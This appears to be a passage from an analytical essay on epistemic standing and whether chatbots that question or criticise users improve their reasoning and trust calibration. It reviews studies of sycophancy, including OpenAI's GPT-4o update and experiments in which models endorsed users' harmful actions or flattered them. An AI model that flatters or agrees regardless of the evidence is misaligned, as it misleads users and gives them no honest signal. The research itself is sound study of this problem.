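# Epistemic standing in human-AI interaction: can a chatbot that challenges users improve their reasoning and trust calibration?

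## Epistemic standing and the argument for a chatbot that challenges

Epistemic standing is how well placed a person is to know things, and whether others treat her as entitled to judge. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have made it a practical matter, because their answers can change both what a person knows and how much she trusts her own judgement. People ask them for facts, and also bring them plans, opinions and half-finished arguments about their health, legal troubles and money.

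Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which is agreement, validation or flattery that the evidence does not warrant. Some researchers and designers have therefore proposed a chatbot that questions, corrects or criticises its users. They hope users would then reason better and learn when to trust the chatbot. Whether this would happen depends on several different claims.

### One plan and four replies

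A woman tells a chatbot that she is going to put her savings into the shares of a single company because they have risen for five years. The plan is risky because she would lose her savings if the company failed. Her evidence is also weaker than it feels. She noticed the company because its shares had gone up, and she has not looked at companies whose shares rose for five years and then collapsed.

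The chatbot could agree, telling her that five years of growth is an impressive record and that she has clearly thought the plan through. This reply would give her no new evidence, but she would probably feel surer of the plan.

The chatbot could ask what she would do if the shares lost half their value in the year she needed the money. The question draws her attention to something her reasoning left out, without giving her any facts about shares. She has to answer it herself, since only she knows what the money is for.

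The chatbot could correct her by explaining that a five-year rise does not show that a share will keep rising, and that money spread over many companies suffers less when one of them fails. She could then weigh these reasons or simply take the chatbot's word. The latter would be deference, which means adopting a source's judgement without weighing the reasons oneself.

Or it could criticise her reasoning. She chose the company because its shares had risen, so the rise cannot also test her choice. To learn anything from five-year records, she would have to find all the companies that once had such a record and see how they did afterwards. This reply takes the most effort to follow. If she understands the point, she can use it again on a fund manager's results or a friend's tip, but otherwise she learns only that the chatbot criticised her reasoning.

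The question, the correction and the criticism are all challenges, in the broad sense of replies that question, correct, criticise or argue against what a user has said. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions from conversation analysis, the study of how people take turns in talk, to sort users' objections to chatbots. An objection can target the truth of a claim, the grounds for it, the speaker's competence, or the speaker's right to give advice at all. The same categories apply to a chatbot's objections. The correction above targets the woman's claim and the criticism targets her grounds. "You don't understand investing" would target her competence without addressing the five-year record.

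### Epistemic position and recognition as a knower

Her epistemic position is how well placed she is to know: the evidence she has, how well she reasons from it, and how well she can judge her sources. The correction adds to her evidence. The question and the criticism work on her reasoning, and so on what Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call epistemic agency in the narrow sense. A person exercises it when she reflects on her own beliefs and questions them, so as to understand more or to hold them for better reasons. (In the broad sense she also changes what other people know, or how a community weighs evidence.)

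The other part of epistemic standing is recognition as a knower, which a person has when others treat her as entitled to know, judge, object and give reasons. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker made failures of this recognition a familiar topic with her account of how listeners wrong a speaker when prejudice leads them to discount her word. *"Knower" as an Ethical Concept* (Congdon, 2018) describes successful recognition as treating someone as a partner in giving and asking for reasons. Others may ask her to back up what she says, and she may ask the same of them.

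Congdon borrows three forms of recognition from the social philosopher Axel Honneth. Epistemic love includes patience with someone who is searching for the right words, and restraint in questioning her. Epistemic respect is due to everyone. It includes holding all people to the same standards of reasoning, and Congdon also cites Kant's duty to look for the truth in another person's errors rather than dismiss them as absurdities. Epistemic esteem goes to particular people for what they know or contribute. In an example Congdon takes from Iris Marion Young, two people arguing about philosophy esteem each other just to the degree that each makes the other think harder.

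If that is right, criticism can express recognition. A chatbot that lets the woman's inference pass, when it would fault the same inference in a textbook exercise, applies a lower standard to her than to others. A gap in expertise does not rule out recognition either. Fricker (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice and Recognition Theory*, points out that people can regard each other as equals in general while one defers to the other as the expert on a particular subject.

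Recognition in Congdon's full sense requires both an attitude and an act that expresses it, and it is doubtful that software has any attitudes. A chatbot can still respond to a user in the way that recognition would require, and researchers can study whether it does.

A single reply can raise one part of her standing and lower the other. Suppose the chatbot answers that people without financial training are not qualified to pick shares, and that she should buy a fund that tracks the whole market. Her position improves, because she now has better advice and her savings are probably safer if she follows it. But her recognition suffers, because the chatbot has neither asked for her reasons nor given any, and has in effect told her that her objections would not count. The reverse happens when the chatbot tells her that she knows her own circumstances best and wishes her luck. That reply fully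 recognizes her right to judge, but leaves her holding the same bad inference more firmly.

The two parts also affect each other. Perhaps the woman has a secure pension, owns her house outright and could afford to lose this money. The chatbot won't find that out unless she mentions it, and she has little reason to mention it to something that dismisses her judgement. Alnasser and colleagues borrow a distinction from conversation analysis between epistemic status, a person's right or access to know something, and epistemic stance, how certain the person sounds. The chatbot may well have better access to facts about shares in general, but the woman has the better claim to know what the money is for and how she would cope with losing it. If the chatbot speaks confidently about those points, it sounds more certain than its epistemic status justifies.

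### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Automation researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though the two are nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. They largely follow Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Studies of chatbots usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording whether people follow the chatbot's advice.

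The attitude influences the behaviour but does not determine it. The woman might distrust the chatbot but follow its advice because it is eleven at night and she has nobody else to ask, or trust it but ignore its advice because she has already decided. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on interviews with students, reports that they considered human instructors more credible sources but relied more on AI, apparently because asking a person had social drawbacks.

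Philosophers tend to mean more by trust than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the two are usually distinguished by how people can react when let down. Someone who trusted a friend can feel betrayed, while someone who relied on an alarm clock can only be disappointed. A trust score in a chatbot study seldom reflects whether the user could feel betrayed, so it is best read as a rating of how reliable the user thinks the chatbot is.

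Reliance can go wrong in either direction. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, take appropriate reliance to be the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This is more demanding than following good advice often. Imagine a chatbot that answers ten questions and gets eight of them right, and three people who use it:

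| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | Rejects wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second user | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third user | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first user accepts every answer the chatbot gives. She does well because the chatbot does well, and she has not shown that she can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The second accepts eight answers in ten, which matches the chatbot's accuracy, but the two she rejects are not the two that are wrong. Only the third accepts exactly the answers that are correct.

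Trust calibration is how well a user's reliance on a chatbot matches its reliability in each case. The second user shows why the match has to hold in each case. In Lee and See's terms, she has calibration, the overall correspondence between trust and a system's capabilities, but lacks resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. A single rating of trust cannot capture resolution. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, criticizes much research for still relying on such global ratings.

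Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are of their own answers and how often they are right. Someone with well-calibrated confidence is right about nine times in ten when she feels 90 per cent sure. The savings plan shows how this differs from trust calibration. If the chatbot agrees with the woman and she becomes surer that the shares will rise, her confidence fits her evidence less well, even if her opinion of the chatbot has not changed. Challenges can also harm confidence calibration, since a chatbot that objects to everything could make her doubt things she had right.

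Trust calibration also requires someone to judge which advice was correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have overextended the idea to fields where often nobody can, including financial investment. They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the possible outcomes are known and the odds at least knowable, from "large-world" problems, in which even the options and goals may be unclear. The woman's decision is mostly a large-world problem. If the shares double next year, the chatbot's agreement will look like good advice and its correction like bad advice, even though luck would not make her inference any sounder. Today, people can judge only narrower claims, such as the belief that five years of gains guarantee a sixth.

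Benk and Sokol also distinguish between helping someone choose among options, pick a way of deciding, and work out what the decision is about. The chatbot's question about the year the user needs the money is help of the third kind. It recommends nothing, so a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss it. Benk and Sokol object to using trust calibration as a general yardstick, though they do not conclude that trust is irrelevant. Their objection applies with some force to advice on a person's savings, but hardly at all to a quiz with an answer key.

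### What studies count as critical thinking

*Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) describes critical thinking as a purposeful process in which people reflect on their own thinking, and which makes a sound conclusion or a solution more likely. Researchers mostly measure this process indirectly. Some ask people how much they questioned or checked. A Microsoft Research survey of 319 knowledge workers did this and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The designer Maggie Appleton cites the survey in an essay that asks for more critical chatbots. Other researchers have people write an argument and score it against a rubric. In the counterargument study, students wrote replies to AI-generated arguments, and both humans and language models graded the replies. A third group sets tasks with known answers, such as spotting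 the false statements in a chatbot's output, and counts the correct answers.

These measures need not agree. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces a questionnaire on how critically people use AI, and reports no association between its scores and performance on the Cognitive Reflection Task, a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. The researchers attributed this to the test, which depends on numeracy and on whether people have seen the questions before, and built tasks closer to what their questionnaire asks about. They may be right, but a claim that a chatbot "improves critical thinking" is still hard to interpret without knowing how critical thinking was measured. The woman with the savings could honestly report that the chatbot had made her think hard, and could write a fluent case against her own plan, yet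 still believe that five years of gains predict a sixth.

### The argument

The case for a chatbot that challenges its users has six premises.

1. Chatbots agree with users more than the evidence warrants, and this harms users' epistemic position.
2. A chatbot can challenge on the merits: it can object when a claim or an inference is faulty and hold back when it is sound.
3. Users reconsider when a chatbot challenges them.
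4. Reconsidering brings them closer to the truth and strengthens their own reasoning.
5. They learn when to trust the chatbot and when not to.
6. The challenge respects them as knowers, and they accept it.

If all six premises hold, a chatbot that challenges people improves both their epistemic position and their recognition as knowers. But each premise can fail independently, and it matters which one fails.

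The first could be true without supporting challenge. If unwarranted agreement is the problem, a neutral chatbot that neither affirms nor opposes the user's view would solve it. It could explain to the woman how shares work without judging her plan. A chatbot that challenges users therefore has to do better than a neutral one, which is a harder test than doing better than a flattering one.

The second premise fails if the chatbot objects regardless of whether the user is right. If the woman had planned to spread her money over many companies, a chatbot built to oppose her would have argued for concentrating it, and she would have been worse off for listening. The premise therefore depends on how a system would decide when to criticise, a design question that Appleton raises.

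Even if the objection is a good one, the woman may dig in, or thank the chatbot and buy the shares anyway, in which case the third premise is false for her. Or she may reconsider and choose something no better, such as a different company whose shares have risen for six years. The fourth premise also has two parts, and one can be true without the other. If she moves to a broad fund because the chatbot told her to, she has a better plan but the same habits of inference, and she may fall for the next tip. Marchal and colleagues suggest that systems that prompt reflection could sharpen people's thinking, but that relying on such systems could weaken it, which they call cognitive deskilling. We could tell which had happened only by seeing what she does later without the chatbot.

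The fifth premise could fail even if she gained from this exchange. If the chatbot contradicted her once and made a valid point, she might decide that it tells hard truths and believe whatever it says next. A good challenge would then have led to over-reliance. A user who found the same chatbot merely contrary might ignore its next warning, which would be under-reliance.

The sixth combines a claim about how the chatbot treats people with one about how they respond. A chatbot could give the woman its reasons, ask for hers and leave the decision with her, and she could still look for one that endorses her plan. Appleton expects some users to object to confrontation and ask for the agreeable version back. Another user might welcome a contemptuous reply, and rate the chatbot highly, because he mistakes contempt for expertise. His rating would not show whether the chatbot had treated him as someone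 whose reasons count.

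## Sycophancy: agreement that tells the user nothing

The first premise is that chatbots agree too much and that this harms users. To test it, researchers have to separate unwarranted agreement from justified agreement, such as agreeing with a user that Paris is the capital of France.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The group, based at Meta, built a language-model grader to apply this test. The grader first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, refuted, contested, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Validating a sound claim does not count as sycophancy, and strongly challenging one counts as a separate fault, inappropriate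 pushback. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 275 of 299 test replies.

Politeness and warmth concern how a chatbot says something, while sycophancy concerns what it endorses. A chatbot could be warm without being sycophantic by thanking the woman with the savings for explaining her plan, saying that it sees why the company appeals to her, and then telling her that five years of gains do not predict a sixth. A curt "Correct, buy them" would still be sycophantic. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

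A chatbot can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her claim but still flatters her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, in which the chatbot affirms the person, including her actions and self-image, whether or not it agrees with her explicit claims.

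How often chatbots do any of this depends heavily on the model and the subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a chatbot and sent them to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent across models. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of the messages whose writers showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent of those whose writers seemed to welcome it.

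Real conversations presumably contain fewer traps. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

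### Training on approval

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then tune it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly with the preference model. In effect, the assistant learns to give replies that people approve of. Approval is a good stand-in for truth as long as the people choosing can recognise a true answer and don't mind hearing it.

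Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said she liked it and less when she said she disliked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the real author when asked. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying she was unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2.

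To see whether human choices were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no single feature shifted the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

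The researchers tested cases where a reply can't be both truthful and agreeable. For 266 misconceptions, they compared replies that confirmed the mistake with replies that corrected it, using the most persuasive confirmations from thousands of attempts. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the confirmation above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the confirmation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the confirmation higher almost half the time. Human judges without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

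This is evidence that approval can favour sycophancy, but not that it always does. When the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several replies, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training had probably contributed.

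### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over two days and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published within days, the company attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

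OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. On this account, the tendency towards agreement existed before the update.

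OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users and released it. The users' approval was unlikely to expose the problem, because it was the same sort of evidence as the thumbs-up signal that had probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and gives no figures, so we cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed compared with other changes in the same update, such as those to memory.

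Work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues from October 2026 weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. They graded replies in three public datasets of human preferences and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had also used, 8.6 points among users voting on the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

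There were exceptions when users made unsound moral claims or claims about their dealings with other people. On these claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the preference depends on who is judging and what they think they are judging. Even if each preference is reasonable, together they could teach a model to agree whether or not the user is right, because agreement will mostly earn a reward if users are mostly right in the training data.

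Developers also use language models to grade replies against written criteria, in place of human votes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on similar criteria for 20 values, and on opposite criteria for comparison. The model agreed inappropriately with 39.9 per cent of test messages when trained on the original criteria and 36.9 per cent when trained on the opposite ones. They had picked the 20 values because they expected this result, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows one way sycophancy could arise, but provides little evidence of how much sycophancy in commercial chatbots arises that way.

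The study's largest effect involved no training. Placing a paragraph describing the user directly before her message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so the figure may not carry over to chatbots that remember real people, but it gives some reason to expect that a chatbot that knows its user well will agree with her more.

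### What an agreement is worth

Suppose the woman with the savings holds a hundred yes-or-no beliefs about companies, such as that one has no debts or that another made a profit last year, and is 80 per cent sure of each. If she is well calibrated, 80 of the beliefs are true. She puts them to a chatbot that judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time.

The chatbot agrees with 56 of her 80 true beliefs and, by mistake, with 6 of her 20 false ones. When it agrees, she should be about 90 per cent sure that her belief is true, since 56 of those 62 beliefs are. It disagrees with the other 24 true beliefs and 14 false ones, so when it disagrees she should be about 63 per cent sure. That is still above 50 per cent because she started out surer of the belief than she has reason to be of the chatbot.

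The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is her confidence beforehand, *a* the chance that the chatbot agrees when she is right, and *b* the chance that it agrees when she is wrong, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With the independent chatbot, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3. With a chatbot that always agrees, both are 1, so they drop out of the formula and she stays at 80 per cent. A chatbot that always disagrees also leaves her at 80 per cent, because it would object whether she was right or wrong.

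Most real chatbots fall somewhere in between. The table also includes one that agrees automatically half the time and judges independently the other half, and another that objects automatically half the time.

| Chatbot | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her confidence after agreement | Her confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
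| Agrees automatically half the time | 85% | 65% | 84% | 63% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 80% | (never disagrees) |
| Objects automatically half the time | 35% | 15% | 90% | 75% |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 0% | (never agrees) | 80% |

Agreement from the half-sycophantic chatbot gives the user little information, but its disagreement is as informative as the independent chatbot's because it never disagrees automatically. The half-contrary chatbot's objections are much less informative than the independent chatbot's, while its agreement is just as informative. Making a chatbot object more often therefore doesn't by itself give users more information.

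All of these figures rest on an assumption of independence. Once we fix whether a belief is true, what the woman thinks about it, and why, should make no difference to the chances of the chatbot saying yes or no. Sycophancy violates this directly, since the chatbot's answer then depends on hers. But a chatbot with no wish to please anyone can violate it too. If she read in a magazine that the company has no debts, and the chatbot draws on the same magazine, the two will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case where both merely repeat the article, the chatbot's agreement should leave her at 80 per cent. She can do something about the first problem by asking whether the company has debts without saying what she thinks. That will not help with the second. (The calculation also assumes that the chatbot is equally reliable on true and false beliefs, and that she knows how reliable it is.)

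A user who knows that her chatbot always agrees will ignore its agreement. Her confidence stays where it should be, but she misses the warnings an independent judge would have given her. The harm is greater if she mistakes the chatbot for an independent judge. Her confidence then rises from 80 to 90 per cent after the first agreement. If she rephrases the question and counts each further yes as new evidence, it rises to 96 per cent after the second and 98 per cent after the third, although beliefs of this kind are still true only 80 per cent of the time. If she made the same mistake with a chatbot that always disagrees, her confidence would fall to 63, then 42, then 24 per cent, and she would end up rejecting a belief that was probably true.

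### True examples, selected to fit

When chatbots agree with a user, they usually give examples and reasons. These may all be true and still mislead because of how the chatbot selected them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats this as a sampling problem.

They imagine a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Based on some data, *d*₀, she gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability. She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, in proportion to these probabilities and tells it to a chatbot, which gives her a new piece of data, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and samples *d*₁ from the world as it is, so over many exchanges her beliefs settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot samples *d*₁ from the data expected if *h*\* were true. She doesn't know this, and updates as though *d*₁ were independent evidence.

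On average, such exchanges get users nowhere:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The left side is the probability that users give a hypothesis after the exchange, averaged over the hypotheses they might have picked and the data they might have received. The right side is the probability they gave it before. The two are equal because the data now come from the users' own beliefs. The overall chance of receiving a particular *d*₁ is the chance that a user picks a hypothesis times the chance that it yields *d*₁, summed over all hypotheses. That sum is also the denominator when users apply Bayes' rule, so it cancels and leaves the belief they started with.

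Individual users' beliefs do change, however. If a thousand people are each 80 per cent sure of a true hypothesis and give the other 20 per cent to a false one, about 800 will tell the chatbot the true hypothesis and about 200 the false one. If the chatbot keeps supplying examples that match what each person said, nearly everyone will end up certain, including about 200 who are certain of the false hypothesis. Users only need to be wrong about where the examples come from for this to happen, even if they aren't vain or prone to wishful thinking.

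Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three must be even. They stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence from a chatbot. The task had three rounds, so each person saw only two sequences after the first.

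Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, different instructions for each of five groups. In the first group, it chose sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's hypothesis, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". In the second, it chose sequences that fitted the rule but not the hypothesis, such as 2, 8, 14. The third group got random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever they had guessed. In the fourth, the chatbot ran the game with no instructions about how to choose sequences. In the fifth, it was told to praise the participant's thinking, using instructions from earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

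Among people who got random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. That compares with 14.1 per cent of people when the chatbot tried to break their hypotheses, 11.8 per cent when it praised the user, 8.4 per cent when it tried to confirm their hypotheses, and 5.9 per cent when it had no special instructions. Between the first round and the last, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and by 5.4 points with the uninstructed chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and by 56.8 points among people who got random numbers. People in this last group had good reason to doubt their answers, since seven in ten still had the wrong rule.

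The comparison between the uninstructed chatbot and the random numbers is the strongest result, with a gap in discovery of 23.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 34). Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the uninstructed chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one. This is weak evidence about discovery, because they counted any difference of less than 11.9 points as equivalent, which is twice the uninstructed group's entire success rate. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in discovery. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random-number group than in any other, which could have affected its results somewhat, though hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference in discovery.

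It is also unclear whether the uninstructed chatbot was sycophantic in the usual sense. Batista and Griffiths mention that it may have taken a stated hypothesis as a request for examples of it, which would be obedience more than flattery. The praise doesn't seem to have held people back, since those whom the chatbot praised did no worse than those who used the uninstructed one. The unsuccessful groups probably needed to see sequences that didn't fit their guess.

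The chatbot that helped most ignored what people thought, rather than agreeing with them or challenging them. People made about half as many discoveries with the chatbot that tried to disprove their hypotheses, perhaps because a sequence like 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "increases by the same amount each time", whereas random even numbers rule out many wrong rules at once. This evidence comes from a single abstract game that took most people about five minutes, but it gives limited support to the first premise and suggests neutrality as the remedy.

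### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

People have more at stake in advice about their own conduct than in a rule about even numbers. Cheng and colleagues studied such advice, and first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong.

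They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because human advisers endorsed the action in 39 per cent of the general requests and the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions. On average, they also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit posters who had lost the vote, but the rate ranged from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, a Chinese model.

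Reddit voters can misjudge right and wrong, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be correct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in a preprint with the same title that their human answers came from highly rated forum replies and professional columnists and probably reflect American norms. Still, it would be odd if the voters had been wrong about half the time, and always by being too hard on the writer.

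Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or did not. Voters had blamed the writer in all four conflicts, but GPT-4o had not. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, all participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

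People who had received the sycophantic replies were surer that they were in the right. Their ratings were higher than the other group's by about 2.1 points (62 per cent) and 1.6 points (43 per cent) in the imagined conflicts, and by 1 point (25 per cent) in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and The Decoder reports that 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after the non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50 per cent after the sycophantic one. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these judgements.

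Participants also liked the sycophantic chatbot better. According to The Decoder, they trusted its competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its moral integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest, mistaking automatic agreement for an independent opinion. The same mistake causes the harm in the calculation above. In one of the experiments, the effects on conviction and repair were stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective.

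How to interpret these differences depends on what the comparison group received. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply took the voters' side and told the participant that she was in the wrong. In the live conversations, the researchers modified the comparison chatbot to endorse users less often than usual. The Decoder describes one exchange in which this chatbot called a user's decision to leave out his brother unjustified and pressed him to consider the brother's point of view. These replies are challenges by the definition used here. The gap between the groups could have arisen because agreement made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them less so, or both. The Decoder adds that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, so the study had no neutral comparison.

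Nobody established who had been at fault in the live conversations, so some of those participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves. But a chatbot built to endorse them would have done so even if they were wrong, so its endorsement gave them no reason to feel surer than before.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o wrote each reply without being told to take sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, talking once with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or understand that person's side less than talking with the neutral one did.

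This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues outright. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, and a person may understand her sister's point of view and still not want to apologise. A null result after one conversation also does not rule out small effects. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic replies seldom mentioned the other person's perspective, and the researchers suspected that this was part of why people became less willing to make amends. If so, we would expect people to become worse at taking that perspective, but they did not when compared with users of a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues saw a similar pattern over three weeks of conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

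For personal conflicts, then, much of the measured harm of agreement may still be the effect of criticism in the comparison group. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, with the same questions about being in the right and making amends, and adding a third group that talks to the neutral chatbot.

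## Questioning, correcting, criticising and playing devil's advocate

The comparison chatbot criticised the man who had left out his brother, and he could accept that verdict without thinking further. It also asked him to consider his brother's point of view, which gave him something to work out. An experiment on "challenge" may be measuring the effect of either the criticism or the request.

### Four kinds of challenge

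The fourth kind of challenge is opposition, in which the chatbot argues against whichever position the user takes. If the woman with the savings wants to buy the shares, it makes the best case it can for not buying them.

| | What it targets | What the user has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Reasons she has not given | Supply them | She has already dealt with the point |
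| Correction | A fact | Check it, or take the chatbot's word | The chatbot has the fact wrong |
| Criticism | The step from her evidence to her conclusion | Follow the objection, then repair the step or drop it | The step was sound |
| Opposition | Her conclusion | Weigh the case for the other side against her own | The case is weak, or she mistakes it for the chatbot's verdict |

A user can accept a correction on the chatbot's word, but a question gives her no claim to accept unless it is loaded. "Have you thought about how reckless this is?", for example, asserts that her plan is reckless. Playing devil's advocate is unusual because the chatbot can argue against her plan without having assessed it.

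Any of the four can be gentle or rude. "You noticed this company because it had done well" and "Only a fool would pick a share that way" may make the same criticism. The tone might affect whether she listens, but not whether the objection is sound. Some proposals for challenging chatbots change the tone and the content of the challenge at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped or hurt.

It also matters why the chatbot objects. It may object because its own assessment supports the objection or because a designer or user instructed it to, and the two objections can read exactly alike. "Assessment" here means only the answer the chatbot would give if nobody had told it which side to take.

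### From provocateur to antagonist

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that AI should act as a provocateur as well as an assistant. Sarkar begins with a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot reported a general consensus that Jefferson was a contradictory figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. A trained historian would ask who put this account together, from what sources, and how other accounts differ. Sarkar wants software to prompt such questions in readers who have not learned to ask them. A correction would not help here, because the problem with the answer isn't a false statement.

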